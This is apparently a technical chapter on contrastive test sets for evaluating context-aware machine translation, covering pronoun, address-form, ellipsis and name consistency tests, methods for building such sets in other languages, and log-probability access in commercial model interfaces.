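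### Why accuracy rose with distance

Müller and colleagues found that, when a pronoun's antecedent was outside the sentence, even the system without context did better the further back the antecedent was, although distance should make the pronoun harder to translate. This system can't see antecedents outside the sentence, so the distance itself can't have helped it.

This is because Müller and colleagues balanced the three pronouns overall but not at each distance, and *es* is the right answer for most items with distant antecedents. They guessed that their looser conditions for *es* caused this imbalance.

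The effect is simple to calculate. At a distance of one sentence, 26.7 percent of the items are *es*, 36.4 percent *er* and 36.8 percent *sie*. If the system without context had its usual accuracy on each pronoun, its accuracy at that distance would be

0.267 × 85 + 0.364 × 17 + 0.368 × 31 = 40 percent

The table repeats this calculation for every distance and compares it with the accuracy that Müller and colleagues measured.

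| Sentences back to the antecedent | Items | Share of *es* (%) | No context, calculated | No context, measured | Best system, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 36 | 46 | 57 | 65 |
| 1 | 7,075 | 27 | 40 | 38 | 58 |
| 2 | 1,510 | 42 | 49 | 47 | 55 |
| 3 | 573 | 48 | 53 | 52 | 55 |
| more than 3 | 442 | 75 | 70 | 67 | 75 |

When the antecedent is one or more sentences back, the calculated and measured figures differ by at most three points, so the mixture of pronouns accounts for nearly all of the rise. The only large gap is at distance zero, where the antecedent is in the same sentence and the system does 11 points better than the figure calculated from its habits.

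The best system leads the system without context by 20 points when the antecedent is one sentence back, which is as far as it can read. Beyond that, its lead is only 3 to 8 points, so its score of 75 percent for very distant antecedents, in the last column, does not show that it handles those best.

Some systems that read only one sentence back still do better than a system without context when the noun is further away, which is puzzling. Müller and colleagues explain this with chains of pronouns. In one film, a character asks "What's with the door?", the next line is "It won't open", and then comes "Is it locked?" The German noun *Tür* is two sentences before the line being tested, but the sentence in between contains the pronoun *sie*. A system can copy the gender from that pronoun without reading the noun. This works only for systems that read the earlier German. The recurrent system that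 read only the earlier English scored 42 percent when the noun was two sentences back, below the 47 percent of the system without context.

The same arithmetic shows how much overall accuracy depends on the mix of pronouns in the test set. Where "it" corresponded to one of the three pronouns in the training data, that pronoun was *es* about 70 percent of the time. On a test set with those proportions, the system without context would score 67 percent and the best system 75 percent, if their accuracy on each pronoun stayed the same. The best system's lead would shrink from 16 points to 8, and a program that always chose *es* would score 70 percent, beating the system without context. These proportions are rough, because the training data also includes "it" in sentences like "it is raining", but the direction of the change is clear enough. When a test set has a majority answer, overall accuracy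 means little without the score of a program that always gives that answer and the system's accuracy on each of the rarer answers.

### Forms of address, omitted words and names

Pronouns like "it" may not be the most frequent problem. In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) first examined which errors a system makes without context. They had a Transformer translate 2,000 pairs of consecutive English subtitles into Russian, one sentence at a time, and asked people to judge the sentences separately and then together.

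The judges accepted 82 percent of the pairs. In 11 percent, at least one sentence was bad by itself. In the other 7 percent (140 pairs), both sentences were good translations but did not fit together. So in about 40 percent of the faulty pairs, each sentence was fine by itself. The judges were told to reject a pair only if no further context could make it acceptable, so the true number of pairs that don't fit together is probably higher.

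| Cause of the misfit | Share of the 140 pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Words that depend on who is speaking to whom | 37 |
| Omitted words | 29 |
| Inconsistent word choice | 14 |
| Ambiguous words | 9 |
| Pronouns and their antecedents | 6 |
| Other | 5 |

Voita and colleagues built contrastive sets for the three most frequent causes of these errors. Each item has a test sentence and three earlier sentences. Every contrastive translation is acceptable Russian on its own and is wrong only when read with the earlier sentences.

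**Forms of address.** Russian has an informal and a formal "you", like French *tu* and *vous*, and verbs change to match. The English rarely shows which one is right, but a character shouldn't switch forms from one sentence to the next. The researchers used a program to find passages that use one form consistently and convert them to the other, then corrected the results by hand. They dropped passages with words like "sir" or "honey", which permit only one form. Russian speakers then judged whether both versions sounded natural, and the researchers discarded the 5.5 percent in which at least one did not. Each remaining passage gives two items, one formal throughout and one informal throughout. In each, the contrastive translation switches the form in the last sentence. As in the French set, a system without context gets exactly 50 percent.

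English speakers can leave out words that Russian needs. After "you saw what happened", the sentence "We all did" means that everyone saw it, and the Russian has to contain the verb "saw". The Transformer instead produced the Russian for "We all wanted". The contrastive translations replace the correct verb with other common translations of "do". A second type of item tests noun endings. In "have you been to her home? Her work?", the Russian for "work" needs the ending that goes with the missing words "have you been to", but the system used the ending for a subject. The researchers collected 500 items of each type by hand.

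**Names.** A name can have several accepted Russian forms. Voita (2019) cites "Fran", which has three possible spellings, and the system in the study translated "Julia" as *Dzhuliya* in one sentence and *Yuliya* in the next. For each form of a name in the earlier sentences, a test item compares a last sentence that repeats that form with one or more that use a different form. BLEU is a poor measure of this consistency, because a translation that uses one spelling throughout is about as likely to miss the reference every time as to match it every time.

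The next table compares four systems. Voita and colleagues' two-pass system translates each sentence separately, then a second decoder revises the draft using the three earlier sentences and their translations. The last system is the recurrent design that had done best on ContraPro.

| System | BLEU | Forms of address | Names | Omitted words: noun endings | Omitted words: verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
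| No context | 32.40 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 53.0 | 28.4 |
| Four sentences translated together | 31.56 | 83.5 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| Two-pass system | 32.38 | 81.6 | 58.1 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| Recurrent, one earlier sentence | 26.68 | 60.9 | 48.9 | 66.4 | 65.6 |

The two-pass system and the system without context differ by 0.02 BLEU points but by 12 to 52 points on the contrastive sets. The recurrent system has by far the worst BLEU score, partly because it is an older and smaller design, but it beats the Transformer without context on all four sets.

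The forms of address also give a clean test of how far back a system can use context, which ContraPro's chains of pronouns prevented. The recurrent system, which reads one earlier sentence, scored 83.0 percent when that sentence showed the form of address. It scored 50.1 and 50.0 percent when the nearest clue was two and three sentences back, respectively. Because the items are balanced, a system cannot beat chance by always choosing the same form, so the score drops to chance when the clue is outside the sentences the system reads.

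Voita and colleagues also varied the share of the two-pass system's training examples in which the draft was a damaged copy of the reference instead of the system's own translation. As that share rose from zero to three quarters, BLEU stayed between 32.31 and 32.45, while accuracy on names rose from 48.7 to 65.0 percent and accuracy on forms of address fell from 84.1 to 80.0 percent. During training, BLEU also levelled off after 40,000 batches while accuracy on names kept rising.

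### The earlier translations come from the reference

In all three sets, the tester gives a context-aware system the earlier sentences along with their translations from the test set, so that the answer marked correct fits the context. A check of the system's own translation for the word *sie* would wrongly penalize it whenever it chose a masculine noun and then correctly wrote *er*. Müller and colleagues cite a study by Guillou and Hardmeier that found considerable disagreement between automatic pronoun scores and human judges for this kind of reason.

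The test supplies correct earlier translations, but in actual use the system has to build on its own. Suppose it takes the bat in the first example for a baseball bat and writes *Schläger*, which is masculine. Then *er* agrees with the earlier German, even though the correct noun, *Fledermaus*, is feminine and needs *sie*. Passing the contrastive item shows only that the system prefers *sie* after *Fledermaus*. Müller and colleagues left open how much accuracy drops when the earlier translation is the system's own.

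Bawden's semi-correct items, which put a wrong noun in the earlier French sentence, give a rough indication. The best system passed 68 percent of them, compared with 77 percent of the items with a correct noun. With 100 items of each kind, this 9-point gap could be chance, but both systems that translated the two sentences together did worse on the items with wrong nouns.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt measured a much larger effect with ContraPro. When they gave the system that favoured *es* the correct German up to the pronoun, it continued with the right pronoun in 72.2 percent of the items. When it had to write all the German itself, its output contained the right pronoun in 47.8 percent.

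Evidence from large language models is mixed on whether a system should rely on its own earlier output. The survey *Beyond the Sentence* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study that found fine-tuned models translated worse when they used their previous translations as context, because errors spread from one sentence to the next. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which models translated a document piece by piece in one conversation, with their earlier translations in view, and did better than when they translated the pieces independently.

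## What does it take to cover a new error type or language pair?

Sennrich expected contrastive pairs to work for other languages and other errors, because only the rule for introducing the error has to change. The rule is the short part, though. His German rules worked because a parser, a morphological analyser and a large corpus already existed for German. Anyone who builds a new set needs four things:

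- translated text that contains the construction often enough, with the neighbouring sentences if the error depends on them
- a program or a word list that finds the construction
- a rule that makes the translation wrong in one respect and leaves the rest alone
- someone who knows the language well enough to confirm that the right version is right and the wrong one wrong

Even for well-resourced languages, suitable text can be hard to find. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) presented ctxPro, a program that searches translated documents for sentences whose translation depends on context. Wicks and Post ran it on film subtitles and on news from the WMT competitions of 2019 to 2022. The table shows what it found for English and German.

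| English construction | Subtitles (22.5 million lines) | News (6,454 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| "it", where the German pronoun needs the gender of an earlier noun | 147,000 | 135 |
| "you", where German has formal and informal forms | 3.9 million | 540 |
| a lone "do", "will" or "would" in place of a full verb | 4,414 | 1 |

A tester with only the news text could not test the last construction at all.

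### A French set with mostly English tools

Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2020), in *Document-level Neural MT*, built a French counterpart to ContraPro, the German pronoun set. The German set relied on coreference programs for both languages. Lopes and colleagues found no adequate one for French, one of the best-resourced languages there are, so they adapted the procedure:

1. A coreference program finds "it" or "they" in the English subtitles, along with the noun it refers to.
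2. An alignment program matches the English pronoun to *il*, *elle*, *ils* or *elles*.
3. A filter keeps only subject pronouns whose antecedent is a noun in both languages, with a French noun of the same gender as the French pronoun. It drops antecedents more than five sentences back, where coreference becomes unreliable.
4. A program reverses the gender of the pronoun and, with the help of a lexicon of French word forms, of the adjectives and participles that agree with it.

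The gender condition in step 3 also catches some mistakes of the English coreference program, because a wrongly chosen noun may have the wrong gender in French. But French has only two genders, so a wrong noun will match about half the time. In an example from Lopes and colleagues, "they do look delicious" follows a line about pies made from apples. The French words for pies and apples are both feminine, so the gender condition is met whichever noun the program chose.

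Each French item has one contrastive translation, while each German item has two. French has two genders and, as Post and Junczys-Dowmunt point out, the wrong pronoun keeps the number of the right one, so *elles* can only become *ils*. Random scoring therefore passes half of the 14,000 French items but only a third of the German ones. The French set is also easier because the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun in 43 percent of its items, compared with 20 percent in the German set.

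Scores on the two sets therefore aren't comparable. Maka and colleagues report in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) that the language model EuroLLM 1.7B scored 94.6 percent on the French set and 84.8 percent on the German one. This difference doesn't show that the model handles French pronouns better than German ones.

### Handwritten rules for seven languages

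Wicks and Post used the same approach for German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Russian, running coreference only on the English. The language-specific work consisted of writing tables of rules. The German table has 18 rows for pronouns, nine for "it" and nine for "you". Each row gives the German form and its case, plus the gender of the antecedent where there is one.

Some rules need only a short word list. In "And now you do", French needs the verb that the English leaves out, here *sais* ("know"). To find such cases, the French rule looks for an English "do" that the alignment program has not matched to *faire* ("do") or *aller* ("go"). Writing such a list takes minutes but requires knowing French.

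Wicks and Post read and checked 100 of the French pronoun items and found 92 correct, three doubtful and five wrong. In two of the wrong ones, "it" referred to nothing, as in "What is it?" meaning "What's wrong?". In another, the English "it" referred to "discipline" and the French *il* to *espionnage*. That item was included because the alignment program had wrongly matched the two nouns.

Wicks and Post also ran the program on the 12,000 items of the German ContraPro. It rejected 5,997 of them, including roughly a quarter of the *er* and *sie* items and more than three quarters of the *es* items. Many of the rejected *es* items contain sentences like "It was your duty", where "it" has no antecedent. A system that tends to write *es* passes such items without using any context. Wicks and Post attributed these items to coreference mistakes, probably made because Müller and colleagues had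 only older programs to work with. The newer program also checked antecedents more strictly, so the two programs disagreed on about half of the items despite having nearly the same design.

### Turning an output test into contrastive items

ctxPro was not designed for contrastive scoring. Each item records the word that should appear in a correct translation, and a script checks whether the system's own output contains it. Maka and colleagues turned these items into contrastive ones for German, French, Polish and Russian. They took the reference translation and replaced the expected word with the expected words of other items of the same type, drawing common words more often because this made the test harder.

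Replacing the correct word with another from a list of expected words needs no linguistic software and hardly any knowledge of the language, but the replacement may not fit the sentence. The expected words for German "it" include *ihn* and *ihm*, which are the wrong case when "it" is the subject, so a model can give them a low probability for their grammar alone. To make up for this, Maka and colleagues gave each item several wrong versions, all of which the reference has to outscore. They used four for gender, five for forms of address and for noun endings, and eight for omitted verbs, after weighing the difficulty for EuroLLM 1.7B against the computation needed for scoring.

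Adding more wrong versions doesn't help if they contain the wrong kind of error. The items on noun endings should test whether a model picks the right case, but a random replacement for the expected noun will usually be a different noun. A model can reject that noun because it doesn't match the English source, whatever its ending. EuroLLM 1.7B scored 94.0 percent on these items in Polish and 96.2 percent in Russian, with five wrong versions per item. Changing only the ending would test case better, but it requires a program that can inflect Polish and Russian nouns.

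The scores for omitted verbs are also odd. EuroLLM 9B scored 58.1 percent in German and 69.0 in French, while the smaller model from the same family scored 88.0 and 91.3. On the German ContraPro, the larger model was ahead by 3 points. Such a large reversal is a reason not to rank models by the converted sets until someone explains it.

### Finding the attention heads that matter

Maka and colleagues mainly wanted a measurement they could repeat thousands of times, because they were looking for the attention heads that help a model use context to choose a word.

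One way to test an attention head is to force it to put 99 percent of its attention on, say, the antecedent while the model is choosing a German pronoun, then measure contrastive accuracy again. If accuracy rises, the link between the pronoun and the antecedent helps the model. EuroLLM 1.7B has 384 heads, and with ten possible links for each head, a full search takes 3,840 runs. For EuroLLM 9B, a full search on ContraPro would have taken 5,824 hours on a graphics processor.

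They therefore estimated the effects first. For each item they calculated

loss = max(0, p(most probable wrong word) − p(right word))

where p is the probability the model gives to a word at that point in the sentence. The loss is zero when the model is right, so only its failures count. Gradients, which measure how the loss changes when an attention value changes slightly, then gave a ranking of all combinations of head and link. Maka and colleagues ran the full test on the top 3 percent in most cases, which saved more than 96 percent of the computing.

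The researchers applied this method to four language models and 50 combinations of model, language and error type. Some attention heads improved accuracy for several links, and even across languages and error types. Other heads already attended strongly to the right word, but strengthening or weakening that attention hardly changed accuracy. The researchers attribute this to other heads doing the same job. Looking at attention alone would have been misleading about which heads matter.

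They then trained individual heads of EuroLLM 1.7B to strengthen a useful link permanently. With one sentence of context, the unchanged model scored 83.14 percent on ContraPro. Training one head raised the score by 1.00 to 2.72 points, depending on the head and the link. BLEU on 10,000 subtitles fell from 21.41 to between 20.90 and 21.39. COMET, a quality score from a neural network trained on human ratings, stayed within 0.0005 of its original 0.7862.

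The training items came from the German part of ctxPro, which draws on the same subtitle collection as ContraPro, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of text. The results for forms of address and noun endings were not statistically significant. Maka and colleagues suspect this is because ctxPro doesn't mark which context word decides the answer for those two types, so they could test fewer links. A set meant for this kind of analysis has to record that word too.

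### Languages without the tools

Poorly resourced languages often lack software that finds the construction being tested. Universal Dependencies, a public collection of sentences that linguists have annotated for grammar, covers 168 languages, according to Jumelet and colleagues, out of roughly 7,000 in the world. Even in those 168, an annotated sentence can be used in a translation test only if someone has also translated it.

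Translated text is scarce as well. FLORES+, a standard collection of professional translations in many languages, has 2,009 sentences. If ambiguous pronouns were as frequent there as in the German news text above, the whole collection would give about 42 items. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) warns that researchers working on such languages tend to build tests from whatever text is available, which may not resemble everyday language or the texts speakers need translated. A rule that edits existing translations can test only the constructions those translations contain.

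Covering a new language pair can take a lot of preparation. For Basque and Spanish, researchers compiled a corpus of whole documents from three domains, then used it to build contrastive tests of gender and forms of address. *TANDO+* (Gete, Etchegoyhen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that adds Basque–French.

Another solution is to leave the poorly resourced language alone and put the error into the English. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias et al., 2026) does this for more than 275 languages. For example, it pairs "The doctor believes the treatment works" with its translation in Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh from Switzerland. A program converts the English into a graph of its meaning, adds a negation to "believe", and generates "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works." The Sursilvan sentence stays the same, and a model should match it with the original English. Other edits swap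 who did what to whom, or replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, such as "bird" for "penguin".

All the software works on English, so the method can be used with any language that has English translations. A language model trained to recognise entailment filters out edits that haven't changed the meaning enough. Michail and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each of their three collections by hand and judged at least 99 percent valid and at least 96 percent grammatical.

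But the method can test only whether a model understands Sursilvan, because the Sursilvan sentences never contain errors. It has no equivalent of Sennrich's agreement test, which checks whether a system can write a language correctly. The program also regenerates the whole English sentence from the graph, so the two versions may differ in more than the intended error. For example, it turned a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies into one about a team that forces dark matter to darken. Michail and colleagues accept such pairs because the roles did change, but a translation system could reject this one just because it is nonsense.

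### Errors written by hand in Greek

In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026), two translation experts took 1,212 English sentences and their Greek translations from FLORES+ and wrote 1,850 wrong versions in 15 categories, without needing a tool to find constructions. Ten categories have 150 items each, and the other five have 50 to 75. Both experts had to approve every wrong version. They had doubts about 18 of the original Greek translations but left them unchanged to stay consistent with FLORES+.

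By editing translations by hand, the experts could test errors that are hard to produce by rule, such as a connective that changes the logical relation between two clauses. They still depended on finding suitable sentences in the text. They wanted 75 items with a wrong unit or currency but found only 50 sentences they could use.

Kalogeros and colleagues tested five sentence-embedding models rather than translation systems. These models turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings, in any language, get similar lists. A model passes an item if the English is more similar to the correct Greek than to the wrong Greek. They also tested COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that rates a translation without a reference. The table gives contrastive accuracy in percent for some of the categories.

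| Error | Items | Five embedding models | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a person, place or organisation | 150 | 93.3–99.3 | 98.7 |
| Number | 150 | 96.7–99.3 | 89.3 |
| Date or time | 75 | 93.3–100 | 72.0 |
| Negation | 150 | 90.0–95.3 | 99.3 |
| Who did what to whom | 150 | 69.3–88.0 | 99.3 |
| Tense and aspect | 150 | 47.3–71.3 | 82.7 |
| Pronoun | 75 | 40.0–61.3 | 89.3 |
| All 15 categories | 1,850 | 81.4–89.3 | 94.5 |

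Some embedding models did no better than chance on tense and pronouns. COMETKiwi did much better on both, but it gave the higher score to the wrong date in 28 percent of the 75 date items. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 38 percent, but even the low end is a weakness in a program that people use to rate translations.

Contrastive pairs can test anything that assigns a score to a source sentence and a translation. A similarity score isn't a sum over tokens, so there is no need to choose between sum and mean. That choice would arise if someone scored the Greek pairs with a translation system, because 450 of the items add or remove pieces of information.

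### Can a language model do the checking?

Speakers who can check a new set are expensive and, for small languages, hard to find, so it is tempting to use a large language model instead. Tang and Qu tested how well this works on the 348 English and 1,693 Quebec French grammar pairs whose human judgments they had reanalysed. Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) judged every pair twice, once by choosing the better sentence and once by rating each sentence separately from 1 to 5.

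When choosing between the two English sentences, the models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7 to 95.3 percent of the pairs, compared with 93.4 percent for a panel of five humans. Because most labels are correct, even a validator that rejects almost none of them will agree with the majority most of the time. Of the few English pairs whose label most judges did not support, the models rejected only 9 to 20 percent, while a single human judge rejected 47 percent. Rating the sentences separately caught more of these pairs but also raised many false alarms. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, no model did better than one human judge.

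The false alarms also tended to be harder pairs. Tang and Qu scored the pairs with ten open language models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among pairs whose label the human judges supported, the models were 18.9 points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings had flagged as faulty than on the rest. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change it.

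In one French pair, the supposedly correct sentence calls oil, acrylic and watercolour *matériaux* ("materials"), and the other calls them *médiums*. Eleven of the twelve judges chose *matériaux*, but only two of the ten tested models preferred it. Every validator flagged the pair, but deleting it removes a model failure that native speakers would recognise.

Tang and Qu suggest that the validators and the tested models learned from similar text. A sentence that a validator flags as unnatural would then also get a low probability from a tested model, so filtering removes the items on which models and people disagree. They did not test this explanation directly. The pairs that a single human judge flagged were also harder for the tested models, by 13.7 points, but the pairs flagged by the language models were harder still, for all seven ways of using them as validators. When the experiment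 was repeated on Dutch pairs with the method fixed in advance, the gap was 13.4 points and the rise in accuracy was smaller, at 1.6 points more than random deletion.

The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so a filtered set can still show which of two models is better. However, the absolute scores become too high, and a figure like Sennrich's human ceiling is only useful if the model scores compared with it are accurate.

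Tang and Qu's pairs have no source sentence. A validator of translation pairs would also see the English source sentence, which might help it, but Tang and Qu did not test this. The entailment filter in *ALEE* could have a similar bias, since it keeps only the edits that a language model recognises as changing the meaning. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, and using several judges, since a panel of three did better than every language model on both the English and the French pairs.

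## Which translation systems can be tested in this way?

Contrastive test sets work only on systems that return a probability for a translation they did not produce. Sennrich called the method "model-agnostic" subject to this condition.

Recurrent, convolutional and Transformer systems can all be tested in this way, whether they output word pieces or characters. So can decoder-only language models, which have no separate encoder and take the source sentence as part of the prompt. The 2016 competition winner could also be tested, because it combined the predictions of its several networks into one probability per token. Older phrase-based systems often could not be, because they could score only sentences that they could produce themselves.

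Some systems return scores that are useless for a particular test. For example, a system that outputs only whole words from a fixed list has to replace every unknown word with the same placeholder. *Ensigns* and the misspelled *Enisgns* would both become that placeholder, so both versions of the sentence would get the same score. The test of unfamiliar names therefore requires a system that outputs word pieces, characters or bytes.

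Models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise a newer difficulty. The probability of a translation Y for a source X is then a sum over every reasoning text R that the model might write first:

p(Y | X) = Σ p(R | X) × p(Y | X, R)

There are too many possible reasoning texts to compute that sum exactly. A tester with full access to the model can skip the reasoning and score Y directly after the prompt, but users may never see the model work this way. Sampling some reasoning texts and averaging the probability of Y over them is closer to real use. The result may then depend mostly on the reasoning, because a model that has drafted a translation there will probably give most of its probability to that draft.

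### What commercial services return

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *Contrastive Conditioning for Assessing Disambiguation in MT*, pointed out that contrastive pairs can't be used on commercial translation services that return only a 1-best translation.

Interfaces to large language models vary more. Some return log-probabilities, but usually only for words the model has just written, and a contrastive test needs them for words the tester supplies. An older OpenAI interface could provide log-probabilities for supplied words, at least for its base models. OpenAI's *Create completion* documents an "echo" option, which returns the prompt along with the model's continuation, and another option that adds log-probabilities. With both switched on, a tester could put the English sentence and a German translation into the prompt and read off the log-probability of each German token. The interface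 accepted only three older models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

For its newer models, OpenAI supplies log-probabilities only with the messages the model writes. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

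In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that one of Google's interfaces would return log-probabilities for the token Gemini had chosen and for its top alternatives. Later, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply said this was intended and that 3-series models no longer return them.

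Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty.

If an interface returns log-probabilities for the model's own output, a tester could try a workaround. The tester would give the model the English sentence and the beginning of the translation, "dass der Plan verabschiedet", and ask for the next word. If the list of top alternatives contained both *wird* and *werden*, the tester could compare their probabilities. This method covers only the first token of the error and gives no figure for words outside the list. It also needs an interface that returns alternatives reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that four GPT-5 series models all returned the log-probability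 of the chosen token, but three of them produced a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives.

In practice, testers can use contrastive pairs only on language models whose weights they can download and run, such as EuroLLM.

### What has to be fixed to repeat a result

Accuracies on the same test set can be compared across systems, even though the underlying scores cannot. In one of Sennrich's examples, the character-level system gave the reference an average negative log-probability of 0.149 per character, or a total of 13.4 over about 90 characters. A system that writes word pieces could give the sentence the same total but split it into 20 pieces. Its average would then be 0.67, more than four times as high, although the sentence is equally probable under both systems. Contrastive accuracy avoids this problem because it depends only on which version scores higher within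 one system, so doubling all of a system's log-probabilities would change the margins but not the accuracy.

Details of processing can get in the way of comparing systems. Sennrich reported two BLEU scores for each system because two widely used scripts split text into tokens differently. On the 2014 test set, the system that read word pieces and wrote characters scored 19.4 with one script and 20.5 with the other, a larger gap than any between his three systems on that set. A contrastive test avoids this problem because it has no output to split and match against a reference, and Sennrich released his pairs together with the evaluation script. Other details can still change the result of a contrastive test.

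| What to fix and report | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The test set and any filtering of it | Wicks and Post's program rejected about half of the ContraPro items, so a filtered copy is a different test |
| Preparation of the text and tokenisation | Text that differs in form from the training data lowers the scores, and unequal token counts shift them |
| The length rule | The sum and the mean can give opposite verdicts on the same pair |
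| The prompt, for a language model | Different instructions can change which version is more probable |
| The context | Results depend on how many earlier sentences the system gets, and on whose translation of them |
| The exact copy of the model | Copies with the same name may store their parameters with different precision |

The last row matters when repeating an experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, the October 2025 study in which GPT-4o chose between French translations, ran its open-weight models in compressed versions that store most parameters in about four bits each. The full versions may give slightly different answers.

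Models that run only on a company's computers are even harder to retest. The study used four OpenAI models. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo to shut down on 23 October 2026 and plans to retire the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rerun that part of the experiment without a special arrangement with OpenAI. By contrast, an open-weight model and a saved test set should give the same accuracy years later, apart from tiny rounding differences.

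### Altering the source instead of the translation

Vamvas and Sennrich's method, contrastive conditioning, can test a system that returns only text. The system translates a sentence as usual. Another translation model, the evaluator, then scores that translation against two altered versions of the English sentence, so only the evaluator has to return probabilities.

One of their sentences is "The assistant asked the doctor if she needs any help." The doctor is the woman here, so a German translation should use *Ärztin* and not the masculine *Arzt*. The procedure has four steps:

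1. The system under test translates the original English sentence.
2. The tester adds a cue to the English, once correctly ("the [female] doctor") and once incorrectly ("the [male] doctor").
3. The evaluator scores the German translation with each altered sentence as its source. The score is the average probability per token, so higher is better.
4. The tester divides the score for the correct cue by the sum of both scores. A result above 0.5 counts as a correct translation.

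For *Der Assistent fragte die Ärztin, ob sie Hilfe brauche*, the evaluator's score was 0.794 with "female" and 0.745 with "male". The overall score is therefore

0.794 / (0.794 + 0.745) = 0.516

and the translation passes. The table compares it with three other translations that Vamvas and Sennrich wrote by hand for the same sentence.

| German for the doctor | Score with "female" | Score with "male" | Overall |
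|---|---|---|---|
| *die Ärztin* (female doctor) | 0.794 | 0.745 | 0.516 |
| *den Arzt* (male doctor) | 0.765 | 0.814 | 0.484 |
| *die ärztliche Fachperson* (medical professional) | 0.404 | 0.393 | 0.507 |
| left out | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.501 |

The overall scores are all close to 0.5 because they are averages over the whole sentence, while the cue mainly affects one or two words. Whether a score is above or below 0.5 is still informative. The two translations that don't reveal the doctor's gender also have the scores closest to 0.5.

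In this arrangement, the German is the same in both comparisons and has the same number of tokens, so length can't favour one side as it can with ordinary contrastive pairs, whether the token scores are summed or averaged. The tester also doesn't need a reference translation or much knowledge of the target language, because all the editing is in English.

The same procedure works for ambiguous nouns. One system used *Teller*, the German word for a dinner plate, in translating a sentence about a van with a certain sequence "on its plate". The evaluator gave this translation 0.56 when the English had "number plate" and 0.76 when it had "dessert plate". The overall score is about 0.42, so the translation fails. A language model suggested the cue words. For each sense, a program kept the three correct and three incorrect cues that best separated right from wrong translations in a set of references.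 The tester uses the highest score from each group of three.

### How well the evaluator agrees with people

Vamvas and Sennrich compared their method's results with those of two language professionals, who each judged up to 200 translations per language and task. The German translations of occupations came from Amazon Translate and the Russian ones from Google Translate, both commercial services of the kind that contrastive pairs can't test.

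They also compared it with the usual method, pattern matching, which looks for known right and wrong words in the output or analyses the gender of the translated noun. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human judgments, in percent.

| Task | Pattern matching | Contrastive conditioning | Contrastive conditioning, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses, German | 83.8 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
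| Word senses, Russian | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Occupations, German | 86.3 | 92.7 | 97.6 |
| Occupations, Russian | 75.5 | 72.7 | 78.2 |

The weighted figures are the highest in every row, but they are not directly comparable with the others. Vamvas and Sennrich ranked the translations in each category by how far their score was from 0.5 and gave the furthest ones the most weight. With four translations, the weights would be proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the method judged only the translation closest to 0.5 wrongly, its plain agreement would be 75 percent and its weighted agreement 100 percent. The pattern-matching figures were not weighted to reduce the effect of difficult cases. The weighted figures do show that the evaluator's mistakes are concentrated near 0.5, so its judgments are more reliable when the score is further from 0.5.

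In the unweighted comparison, pattern matching did better than contrastive conditioning in three of the four rows. However, the comparison on word senses favoured pattern matching. People judged only the translations in which pattern matching had found neither a right nor a wrong word. Vamvas and Sennrich assumed that pattern matching was correct on all the others, so any disagreement there counted as an error, even if contrastive conditioning was right.

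The occupations had no such bias. For German, contrastive conditioning was ahead by 6.4 points, and the human judges agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). For Russian, it was 2.8 points behind, but the judges' kappa was only 0.20. Russian speakers use masculine nouns for many occupations whatever the person's gender, so whether such a translation is wrong is partly a matter of opinion, and the Russian result is weak evidence about either method.

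Different evaluators produced similar rankings. Vamvas and Sennrich ranked 27 systems with three or four separately trained evaluators, and the average correlation between the rankings ranged from 0.88 for Russian occupations to 0.99 for German ones.

### What contrastive conditioning found

Vamvas and Sennrich used the method to study distilled systems, which learn from translations written by a larger system, the teacher, instead of by people. They suspected that this training would make rare translations even rarer. In the English–German training data, 39.4 percent of the common occupation nouns had a clearly male translation and 3.6 percent a clearly female one. In the teachers' translations of the same data, 44.5 percent were clearly male and 3.4 percent clearly female.

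They then measured each system's accuracy on rare and frequent word senses, and on male and female occupations, and kept the lower figure of each pair, which was consistently the one for rare senses or for women. At the same BLEU score, distilled systems were 6.5 points worse than others on German word senses, 2.1 on Russian word senses, 7.6 on German occupations and 5.2 on Russian occupations. All four differences were statistically significant. Distillation is popular because small distilled systems translate quickly with little loss in BLEU, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would miss this loss of accuracy.

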